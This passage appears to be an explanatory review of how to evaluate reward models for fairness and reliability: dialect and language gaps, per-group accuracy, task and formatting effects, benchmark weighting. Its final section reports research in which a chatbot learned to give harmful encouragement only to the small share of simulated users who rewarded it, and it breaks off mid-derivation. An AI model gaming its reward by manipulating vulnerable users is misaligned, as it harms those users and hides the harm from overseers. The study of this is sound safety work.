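Choi and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for exceeding the limits. Starting from three small language models, they trained reward models on PRISM, where the groups consist of people who gave feedback. They then tested the results on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotypes about the people described. On questions with too little evidence for an answer, the bias score fell in all nine combinations of model and definition. The largest drop was for Gemma-2-2B with demographic parity, from 14.73 to 6.81, and the smallest was for Qwen-2.5-1.5B with equalized odds, from 11.44 to 10.87. Accuracy on BBQ fell by at most 1.9 percentage points, and some scores improved, one by 4.4 points.

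These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the fairness penalty. The BBQ comparison was with the original language models, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the penalty. The reward models also chose between ready-made answers, which is a weaker test than training a policy. Choi and colleagues offer a proof that a fairer reward model leads to a policy that is at least as fair, up to a small error, but BBQ doesn't test that claim.

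Equal agreement across groups can also come with lower accuracy for all of them. A reward model with accuracies of 90% and 80% in two groups has a gap of 10 points, while one with 75% in both has no gap but is less accurate for each group. An evaluator should therefore report each group's score and the worst-slice score as well as the gap. As with the hospital risk score, none of these measures can detect labels that mean different things in different groups. Elle's comparison of rewards with survey answers also measures agreement by group, but it measures agreement with opinions rather than with choices between responses.

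### Measures for the policy

The policy's win rate in a slice is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to that of a fixed comparison model:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

*RewardUQ* uses "win rate" for the reward model's pairwise accuracy, so readers need to check which meaning is intended. The judge should not be the reward model used in training, because the policy was trained to score well on it. Win rate also depends on the model the policy is compared with. If both models write poor Swahili, the policy can have a 50% win rate in both Swahili and English even though Swahili speakers get much worse answers than English speakers.

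The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the policy declines to answer. Evaluators should measure it separately for requests that the policy should refuse and requests that it should answer. Otherwise, a slice with many dangerous requests would have a high refusal rate even if the policy behaved perfectly, and a low overall rate could hide refusals of ordinary medical questions from one group.

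The error rate is the share of answers that contain a mistake, according to an expert or an automatic check. It can mislead when the policy refuses some questions. Suppose two groups each ask 100 questions. The policy answers all of the first group's questions and gets 10 wrong, but refuses 50 of the second group's and gets 5 of the rest wrong. The error rate is 10% for both groups, but the first group receives 90 correct answers and the second only 45. Counting errors as a share of all questions would make the second group look better off, at 5%. The evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals as shares of all questions.

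The harm rate is the share of responses or conversations that meet a stated definition of harm. Choi and colleagues report a relative measure instead. Their reward models picked one of ten responses to prompts that mention various groups of people, and a separate model scored toxicity. For Gemma with equalized odds, toxicity was 0.193 times its level without this selection. That is a large improvement, but the ratio would be the same whether toxicity fell from 0.5 to about 0.1 or from 0.05 to about 0.01. It also combines all the groups mentioned. A harm rate for each slice would show how much harm remains and whom it affects. Severe harms need a separate count, because a rate that counts a rude remark and advice to stop taking insulin equally could fall while the policy became more dangerous.

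## Do reward models judge less accurately for some groups of people?

Reward models from around 2024 judged less accurately when researchers translated a test from mainstream English into African American Language or other languages. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points for African American Language. For other languages, the average drop was about 3% for chatbots acting as judges and more than 8% for trained reward models. These results compare accuracy across kinds of text, not groups of people. Direct evidence on whether reward models agree equally well with different groups of human judges is harder to find.

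### The same test in two dialects

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on two versions of the same preference pairs, one in mainstream English and the other in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The content and the preferred response were the same in both versions, so any difference in accuracy should come from the dialect or from flaws in the translation. Comparing prompts written by speakers of each dialect could mix the effect of dialect with the effect of difficulty, because the speakers may ask different questions and some questions are harder to judge.

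The researchers started with the 2,985 pairs in *RewardBench* and removed those containing computer code, since translating a keyword can break a program. This left 1,843 pairs. Software then rewrote each prompt and both responses using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Three AAL speakers had earlier checked the grammar rules and found each at least 91.4% accurate. Linguistics students who speak AAL had given the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

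All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL version, by 1 to 7 points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them, in a test that uses only the pairs a model ranked correctly in one version and wrongly in the other. The average error rate rose from about 22% in mainstream English to 26% in AAL. Even the most accurate model, InternLM2-20B, fell from 89% to 85%, so it made over a third more errors in AAL.

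Some of the errors concerned safety. In mainstream English, one reward model scored a refusal to the question about the partner's PIN above a response that gave the PIN, but in AAL it scored the refusal lower. Other errors made the higher-scoring answer less helpful. When someone asked where to have a sick dog put down, another reward model gave the higher score in mainstream English to a sympathetic answer that suggested a vet, but in AAL to a flat refusal. Mire and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the failures, so the examples don't show how common each kind is.

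The design assumes that the preferred response is still the better one after translation, which the researchers checked only to a limited extent. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) offers some indirect support. Elle used a model that measures similarity in meaning to compare mainstream English sentences with versions that a similar rule-based system had produced in five dialects, including AAL. The average similarity was above 0.98 for every dialect, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But a similarity score can miss a small change, such as a lost "not", and a preference label sometimes depends on such a detail.

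The translations were also a mild form of AAL. An automatic dialect classifier estimated the AAL share of the preferred responses at 6% before translation and 10% after, compared with 39% for AAL texts written by people. A reward model could therefore lose more accuracy on AAL written by people than it did in this test. It could also lose less, if unnatural phrasing in the translations caused part of the loss.

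### Human-written texts give mixed results

Texts by real AAL speakers could help separate these explanations. Mire and colleagues had 2,365 such texts, mostly tweets, each paired with a mainstream English version written by a person. The texts had no prompts or preference labels, so the researchers could not measure accuracy and compared average scores instead.

On the human-written texts, nine reward models scored the AAL texts higher, six scored the mainstream versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The differences ranged from 0.65 standard deviations in favour of AAL to 0.34 in favour of mainstream English. On the rule-based translations, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. In a second analysis of the human-written texts, as the classifier's AAL share increased, scores fell for nine models and rose for the other eight.

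The reward models may have penalised awkward translations rather than AAL itself. Alternatively, scores for tweets without a prompt may mean little, because reward models learn from responses to prompts. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Preference pairs written and labelled by AAL speakers would be a much better test, and Mire and colleagues recommend collecting such human-written pairs.

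They also compared two replies to the same AAL prompt, one in AAL and one in mainstream English. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt would be harmless, but it can't explain this gap because both replies answer the same prompt. Training on these scores would tend to push a policy towards answering AAL speakers in mainstream English. However, the AAL replies were produced by the translation rules, so awkwardness could again explain part of the difference.

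It is also unclear whether AAL speakers would want replies in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because the reward model picks the worse of two answers more often when both are in AAL than when both are in mainstream English.

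### Possible causes of the dialect gap

Mire and colleagues ran the dialect classifier on the public datasets used to train the reward models and found consistently little African American Language (AAL). This shortage is a plausible cause of the models' lower accuracy on AAL, but the researchers did not test it by training reward models with more AAL.

*The Dialect Tax* suggests that preference data is not the only source of gaps between dialects. Elle followed texts in AAL and mainstream English through the stages of a language model's development, starting with the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. AAL texts averaged 0.07 more pieces per word. To test whether this caused errors, Elle had nine language models read reasoning questions one character at a time. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way a finished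 model splits text does not explain the gap.

Elle then looked at how a single text would change a model's parameters during pretraining. A mainstream English text and its AAL version changed the parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated mainstream English texts did. This suggests that what a model learns from mainstream English carries over poorly to AAL, even when the content is the same.

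The reward models in *The Dialect Tax* gave higher scores to isolated word pieces found only in AAL than to those found only in mainstream English. In complete reasoning problems, they penalised dialect by amounts that varied with the task and model. This contrast resembles the one between the tweets without prompts and the translated benchmark in *Rejected Dialects*, and it supports the view that scores for text without context are a poor guide. However, these gaps in reward do not show how often the models ranked a pair wrongly.

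Language models show a similar bias towards mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that, after a passage in AAL, all six models it tested gave a higher probability to a continuation in mainstream English than to one in AAL. In a multiple-choice version of the test, however, Gemma-3 chose the AAL continuation 63.4% of the time. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model may inherit some of this bias. If so, adding AAL to the preference data might reduce the accuracy gap without closing it.

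### Accuracy across languages

In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to whole languages. They translated *RewardBench* into 23 languages with Google Translate, and people checked the translations and removed flawed items, leaving about 2,870 pairs per language. The researchers compared trained reward models, chatbots acting as judges and DPO-trained language models, selecting models with 3 to 104 billion parameters. DPO training raises the probability of preferred responses, so the size of the increase can serve as a reward score.

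Chatbots lost an average of 3% compared with English, and 6% at worst. The other two types each lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst. The results for five of the ten best scorers show how much an average across languages can hide:

| Scorer | Type | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chatbot | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chatbot | 76.6% | 74.3% (Korean) | 77.8% (Dutch, Portuguese) |
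| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Reward model | 70.5% | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO-trained | 68.1% | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |

Gemma and URM have almost the same average, but their worst-slice scores differ by more than 10 points. A developer who compared only the averages could pick the model that is much worse at scoring Hebrew.

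The loss also depended on the task. URM scored 20.8 points lower on ordinary chat in the other languages than in English, but only 3.4 points lower on safety. Across the ten best scorers, the average loss was 6.2 points on chat and 2.3 on reasoning. An evaluator who tested only reasoning in each language would have missed most of the problem.

Some of the apparent loss may come from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation system, scores were 1 to 3% lower. They also asked native speakers to choose between responses. After corrections, the speakers agreed with the benchmark's labels on 94.2% of the sampled pairs in Hindi, 95.3% in Indonesian and 98.0% in Spanish. If 6% of the labels were wrong in some language, a reward model that judged 85% of the pairs correctly would appear to get only about 81% right (0.94 × 85% + 0.06 × 15%). Bad labels could therefore explain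 a gap of 3 or 4 points, but they are unlikely to explain URM's gap of nearly 16 points between Spanish and Hebrew.

Problems with translated tests also affect evaluations of language models. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) argues that translation errors and details of the evaluation skew multilingual results. In its first results, GPT-5 scored 17.6% lower in French than in English, even though French has plenty of training data. An evaluator who finds a gap like this should check the test items before attributing it to the model.

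### What newer multilingual tests show

Newer scorers do better on average. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model acting as judge, both beat the scorers from the original *M-REWARDBENCH* study. But a higher average could come mainly from languages in which scorers already did well, so it doesn't show that the gaps between languages have closed. *mR3* (2025) states that reward models still do worse outside English, but it relies on earlier studies, including *M-REWARDBENCH*. *Lost in Translation* (2026) extends testing beyond text by expanding a benchmark for models that judge answers about images to 25 languages.

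*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that four reward models and four chatbot judges gave to the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between the amount of text and the score was −0.81. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the differences between fields in the arXiv abstracts, because the responses here are translations of one another.

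These score levels matter when a developer uses one cut-off for every language. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off for each reward model and type of task so that half of all responses would pass. For the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B, 23% of the English responses to safety prompts passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. When the prompt was why free speech leads to hate speech, the rejected response accepted that premise. It scored −4.51 in English and failed, but its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed. The reward model ranked the rejected response below the preferred one in both languages, so pairwise accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

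Zhou and colleagues report pairwise accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. They describe both languages as reliable, but the error rate is nearly twice as high in Ukrainian as in English (13% versus 7%). They also report accuracies above 90%, though not for every task and language. Two of their four reward models, URM and BTRM, averaged 76.2% and 70.5% on *M-REWARDBENCH*. These two models are uneven in both accuracy and score levels.

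The researchers suspected that models give higher scores when they are less certain. Higher scores were associated with uncertainty, but language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for uncertainty. A separate cut-off for each language would help, but it requires software to identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

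Most of this evidence comes from old and fairly small reward models, so the exact losses in accuracy may not apply to newer or larger ones. The 17 in *Rejected Dialects* had 1.7 to 19.3 billion parameters and ranked fairly high on *RewardBench* at the time, and the four that Zhou and colleagues tested date from about 2024. But two results give some reason to expect that gaps persist. When Zhou and colleagues tested two newer chatbot judges on safety prompts, the share of responses that passed still varied between languages by 19.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.7 for Qwen3-32B. In *The Dialect Tax*, every family of language models, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately on questions in AAL.

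### Accuracy on each group's own labels

Translated tests use one set of labels for everyone, so they can't show whether a reward model predicts some people's preferences better than others'. Testing that requires knowing who made each judgement. PRISM is one of the few preference datasets that records this. Its 1,500 participants talked to language models and rated the responses, and it includes each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and education. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) used PRISM and another dataset, COMMUNITY, mainly because both contain information about individual users.

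The evaluator should test the reward model on people who are not in its training data, since otherwise the model may have learned their individual tastes. *PEBS* (2026) split 1,391 PRISM participants from 75 countries in this way. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 1,113 of them predicted the choices of the other 278 with 64.00% accuracy on 5,402 pairs. A 0.5-billion-parameter model was only about three points less accurate. An evaluator could divide the same pairs by age, education or region and calculate the accuracy for each group.

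Accuracy estimates for small groups would be imprecise even in a dataset of this size. A group that made up 5% of the 278 people would have about 14 members and 270 pairs. At 64% accuracy, the 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 70%, and it would be wider after accounting for each person supplying many of the pairs.

A gap would also be hard to interpret, because PRISM participants both write the prompts and judge the responses. Lower accuracy for older people could come from how they write prompts or from what they like in an answer. It could also come from inconsistent ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where a participant rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search looked only for inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases do not show how common they are. But if one group rated less consistently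 than another, a reward model would appear less accurate for that group even if it had learned both groups' preferences equally well.

Some related studies do compare models with groups of judges. *MixDPO* found weaker results for judges with less common levels of education, but it tested DPO-trained language models. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four general language models with people who had rated harmful content in four datasets. It found that the models were consistently misaligned with certain sociodemographic groups, but they had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their task was to label posts rather than choose between responses. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites earlier findings that models can predict majority preferences well but minority preferences badly. It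 is a position paper and reports no measurements of its own. Together, these results make it plausible that reward models are less accurate for some groups of judges, but they don't establish how large the difference is.

### Matching a group's opinions

Elle's earlier study, *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared rewards with the survey answers of demographic groups. Survey answers are percentages and rewards are arbitrary numbers, so Elle first had to put them on the same scale. For a question q with several possible answers, the reward model scores each answer c, and the following formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

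share of answer c = exp(r(q, c)) / sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all answers c′

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle then compared these shares with the share of each group that chose each answer. The survey answers have an order, such as from "very good" to "very bad", so the comparison used the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average number of steps that the answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with N answers:

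alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The final figure is the average alignment over all questions, where 1 means a perfect match. Suppose a group's answers to a four-option question divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the reward model's shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The distance is one step out of a possible three, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The order of the groups was fairly similar across reward models overall, but it was more stable for some attributes than for others. The rank correlation between models was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

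The alignment figures are harder to interpret. If a reward model scored all four answers in the example equally, each would get 25%, and the model's alignment would be 0.83 both with the group and with a group that held exactly the opposite views. A reward model that scores all the answers equally can therefore look better aligned with both groups than one that favors some answers. This is a good reason to focus on the order of the groups, as Elle does, although the spread of a model's scores can affect the order too.

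A reward model could also match a group's opinions but misjudge responses to its prompts. For example, it could reproduce the views of low-income Americans on immigration and still score a wrong answer higher when one of them asks about a tax form. Measuring alignment with survey answers can't reveal such errors, because the survey questions have no correct answers. The questions in BBQ, which invite stereotypes, do have correct answers. In Elle's test on BBQ, both strong and weak reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women. However, this measures accuracy on text about disabled people rather than text written by them.

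Elle also tried to improve the match by telling the reward models whose views to represent, but this did not work reliably. One method added a short biography, such as "I was born as a female". Another told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, and the third added a survey question about the person and its answer. All three had statistically significant but very small effects (0.064 to 0.148), and most models matched the groups better without any of them. Elle ran these models between March and November 2024, and the largest had 13 billion parameters, so newer reward models might respond better.

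## Does reward-model accuracy depend on the task and the form of the text?

Accuracy depends heavily on both the task and the form of the text. In tests from 2024, two well-known reward models averaged about 60% across five subjects but could not tell working code from broken code, and one of them did clearly worse than guessing. Several others were wrong more often than right when people had preferred the shorter response. The ranking of reward models also changes with the weight an evaluator gives to each task.

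### Two definitions of the better response

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two sets. The first consists of votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. The researchers sampled 50,000 votes so that 20 popular language models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 pairs. About 55% of the prompts are in English.

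The second set uses prompts with answers that a program can check. They come from five existing benchmarks, on general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Four language models answered them, giving 32 responses to each prompt. With a few exceptions, the researchers dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, which left 2,555. They then drew five pairs of responses for each prompt, each pair containing one correct and one incorrect response. The same language model wrote both responses in a pair, so a reward model could not do well just by recognising the style of a stronger model.

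The two sets can disagree because people sometimes prefer a wrong answer. Jung and colleagues looked at LMArena votes on mathematics questions where two chatbots had judged one answer correct and the other incorrect. Voters picked the correct answer 74% of the time.

### Worse than guessing on code

Average accuracy on the checkable questions hid large differences between subjects. The last row below is a simple baseline that favours the longer response:

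| Reward model | Average | Knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% |
| internLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 67% | 73% | 55% | 44% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 54% | 63% | 53% | 59% | 54% |
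| Length baseline | 46% | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% |

A developer who went by the average would choose internLM2-7B over Skywork-Gemma, although internLM2-7B is 15 points worse on code. The coding set has just over 500 prompts, with five pairs each. Even if the five pairs from each prompt counted as one observation, the 95% interval for internLM2-7B would run from about 40% to 48%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Nemotron's 49% is indistinguishable from guessing.

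Length probably explains part of the failure. The baseline's 31% means the wrong program was usually longer, so a reward model that favours length would do badly on code without losing much elsewhere. OffsetBias, trained on data meant to counter such biases, did best on code. But length cannot explain the whole failure, because Nemotron shows no sign of favouring length in the human votes.

Accuracy on coding can also mean either how often a reward model agrees with people's preferences or how often it picks the program that works. On the coding prompts in the LMArena set, internLM2-7B agreed with 63.5% of the votes, more than most of the other reward models. It had learned a fair amount about which answers people like, but not which programs work. Evaluators who report coding accuracy should therefore state who or what decided which response was better.

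Frick and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of K responses and plotted how often the pick was correct as K rose from 1 to 32. On the coding questions, many reward models made worse picks when choosing from more responses, an effect called over-optimisation. An average over the five subjects can hide this.

For coding, the weakest reward models scored 56.2% (internLM2-7B) and 56.7% (Nemotron), compared with 56.8% for the length baseline. These published scores appear to be the highest point on each curve. The length baseline is usually wrong about code, so its highest score should be at K = 1, where the pick is random. The two reward models therefore apparently never beat a random pick.

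The loss also depended on which language model wrote the responses. Across all five subjects, internLM2-7B's score fell from a high of 63.0% to 58.8% at K = 32 on responses from Gemma 2, and from 56.5% to 46.2% on responses from Claude 3 Haiku. An evaluator should therefore run this test on responses from the policy the developer intends to train.

### When the shorter response wins

A baseline that picks the longer response agreed with 59.8% of LMArena votes. Frick and colleagues also report accuracy on the pairs in which the shorter response won, where 5 of the 13 trained reward models scored below 50%. Starling-RM-34B was the third most accurate of the 13 overall, at 62.9%, but got only 39.2% of these pairs right. Nemotron was ninth overall, at 59.3%, but had the highest accuracy on these pairs, at 62.7%.

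A low score on this slice does not prove a bias. The slice consists of pairs in which the longer answer was worse, so any reward model that gives length some weight will lose accuracy on it, even if longer answers are usually better. Accuracy on the other pairs provides a useful comparison. If the slice contains about 40% of all the pairs, Starling-34B was right on roughly 79% of the rest and Nemotron on about 57%. Starling-34B's 40-point difference between the two groups suggests that it relied heavily on length. Nemotron's difference is small and in the opposite direction.

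### When formatting favours the wrong answer

A cleaner test varies the style of a response separately from its correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) starts with a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts about chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote most of these responses and then produced three versions of each: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

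Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. The correct response is the more detailed or more heavily formatted one in the three "easy" pairs, and the incorrect response is in the three "hard" pairs. In the three "normal" pairs, both responses have the same style.

For example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". Adding a few words to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's.

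Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models in the test, had an overall accuracy of 70.1%. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, did no better, at 69.5%. When style favoured the wrong answer, Skywork-Reward's accuracy fell to 46.6%. That is close to guessing, but with more than 1,300 prompts, a result that far below 50% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The overall figure gives easy, normal and hard pairs equal weight, but if a policy writes every response in much the same style, most of its pairs will be normal. If training makes the policy's answers longer and more elaborate without making them more accurate, hard pairs become more common, and the reward model is least reliable on those.

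The test is also weaker for code than for chat, because the responses differ less in length. In chat, the short correct responses average 40 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) and the formatted ones average 423. In code, the averages are 503 and 664. A reward model could therefore lose less accuracy on code than on chat and still be influenced by style when it judges code.

### Scores by task in *RewardBench 2*

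The reward models above date from 2024. Malik and colleagues tested newer ones on the six subsets of *RewardBench 2*. Guessing gives 25% on all of them except Ties, which has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score reflects whether a model puts every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether it treats the correct ones as roughly equal. Here are four of the leading models:

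| Subset | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.7 |

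The models in the table have very different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a chatbot acting as judge, is best at mathematics and worst at recognising on-topic answers. QRM-Gemma is excellent on safety but gets fewer than two in five precise-instruction prompts right.

Some of these differences come from the training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork. The best model trained on Tulu averaged 69.4, and the best trained on Skywork averaged 70.5. But the Tulu model scored higher on factuality, 75.4 to 62.5, and lower on staying on topic, 76.2 to 92.3. Combining the collections raised the average to 72.8 and nearly matched the better score on each of these subsets. For mathematics, the starting model mattered more, and reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B outscored some reward models ten times their size.

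### How weights decide the winner

The averages above weight all six subsets equally, but a developer might reasonably want different weights. Applying four sets of weights to the published scores gives:

| Weights | Skywork-V2 | LMUnit | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six equal | **84.1** | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| Ties left out, others equal | **84.7** | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| Precise instructions left out, others equal | **87.7** | 87.6 | 83.0 |
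| Mathematics 50%, others 10% each | 81.5 | 78.3 | **83.6** |

For a mathematics tutor, the third-placed model in this table becomes the first. For example, Gemini's score with the last set of weights is

0.5 × 89.8 + 0.1 × (75.5 + 61.9 + 88.1 + 80.5 + 81.1) = 83.6

If the other five subsets share the remaining weight equally, Gemini overtakes Skywork once mathematics counts for about 40%.

Almost all of Skywork's lead over LMUnit comes from the 160 precise-instruction prompts. Even when subsets are weighted equally, those on which models differ more have more influence on the ranking. The 21 leading models score between 88.1 and 96.9 on safety, but between 35.0 and 66.3 on precise instructions.

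Researchers also change the weights for practical reasons. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset because it does not fit the paper's method, in which a judge picks the best of four responses. On the published scores, dropping Ties would not change the winner but would move Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from sixth place to third. *Beyond Rubrics* also sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining subset to develop its method, leaving only 60 precise-instruction prompts for testing. A score of 60% on those would have a 95% interval from about 48% to 72%.

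Chatbot rankings also depend on the task. Jung and colleagues found that none of the eight Claude models in their LMArena data ranked in the top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five on data processing and analysis. A developer who knows what the policy will be used for should decide how much weight to give each task before looking at the scores, since almost any strong model can come first under some set of weights.

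### Does the average or the weakest slice predict the trained policy better?

A benchmark score is useful to a developer if it predicts how good the trained policy will be. To test whether scores do this, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response that each reward model scored highest became the preferred response, and one drawn at random became the rejected one. The researchers then trained on these pairs with DPO. In September 2024, visitors to LMArena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

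Athene-RM-70B produced the best policy, with an LMArena score of 1216, and Nemotron the worst, with 1172. On the usual scale for such scores, the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained starting model's 1178, but those differences are within the margin of error.

The researchers then compared ways of summarising each reward model's agreement with human votes in six overlapping categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs of similar responses. They rescaled the scores so that every category had the same average and spread. A score near the bottom of a reward model's six (a low quantile) predicted the policies' LMArena scores better than one near the middle or top. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM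 Judges* suggests that a policy can exploit weakness in any one domain during training.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Recalculating from the published accuracies gives a correlation of about 0.71 for the mean of the six categories, 0.76 for the lowest and 0.79 for the second lowest. With nine models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.96, which is too wide to establish that the low quantile is a better predictor than the mean.

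Much of the correlation also comes from the two Athene reward models, which some of the same researchers built and which produced the two best policies. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.28 for the mean and 0.45 for the second-lowest category.

For the five subjects with checkable answers, the same calculation gives the opposite result, about 0.55 for the mean and 0.30 for the lowest score. The main reason is internLM2-7B, which produced the third-best policy of the nine despite scoring 44% on code. The choice between the mean and a low quantile therefore seems to depend on which slices an evaluator includes, but nine reward models trained with one method on one language model are too few to settle it.

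There is better evidence that an average score is informative for best-of-K sampling. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select from 16 responses per prompt on seven other benchmarks, and the correlation between average *RewardBench 2* score and average result was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive subset. The relationship was much weaker when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, as long as the reward model and its training data suited the policy.

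Neither result shows whether a reward model that is weak on one kind of task produces a policy that is weak on the same task. The LMArena scores of the nine policies combine votes on every kind of prompt, so internLM2-7B's policy could have come third overall even if it wrote worse code than the others. Testing this would require measuring the policies' code separately, with the same automatic checks that revealed the reward model's weakness.

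## Can reward gaming be confined to a small group of users?

Reward gaming can be confined to a small group of users, at least in theory and in simulations. The standard training objective can make a policy much more harmful to a small group while its overall rate of harm falls, because the best response to a prompt doesn't depend on how common the prompt is. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, 2% of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else normal advice. Two studies at Meta found reward gaming with real users, but neither reports whether vulnerable people got more of it.

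### Why a prompt's frequency drops out

Policy training maximises the average reward minus τ times the distance from the starting model. In the form that Liu, Shi and Sun give, both terms sit inside one average over prompts, so the objective is a weighted sum:

p(x₁) × J(x₁) + p(x₂) × J(x₂) + …

Here p(x) is the share of prompts that are x, and J(x) is the result for that prompt alone:

J(x) = average of r(x, y) − τ × average of ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

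Both averages are over the responses y that the policy π gives to x, and π₀ is the starting model. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π₀, written D(π, π₀).

If the policy can answer each prompt independently of the others, the developer can maximise each J(x) separately. Multiplying J(x) by p(x) changes how much the prompt adds to the total, but not which policy maximises J(x). To find that policy, define

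π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x, y) = τ ln[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + τ ln Z(x), and substituting this into J(x) gives

J(x) = τ ln Z(x) − τ × D(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence D(π, π*) is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which takes the starting model's probabilities and reweights them by exp(reward / τ). The frequency p(x) does not appear in it. (Many papers write β instead of τ.)

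### A group with 36% harm and a falling average

Suppose every response is either harmful or safe. Dividing the formula for harmful responses by the one for safe responses gives

odds of harm after training = odds before × exp(reward advantage of harm / τ)

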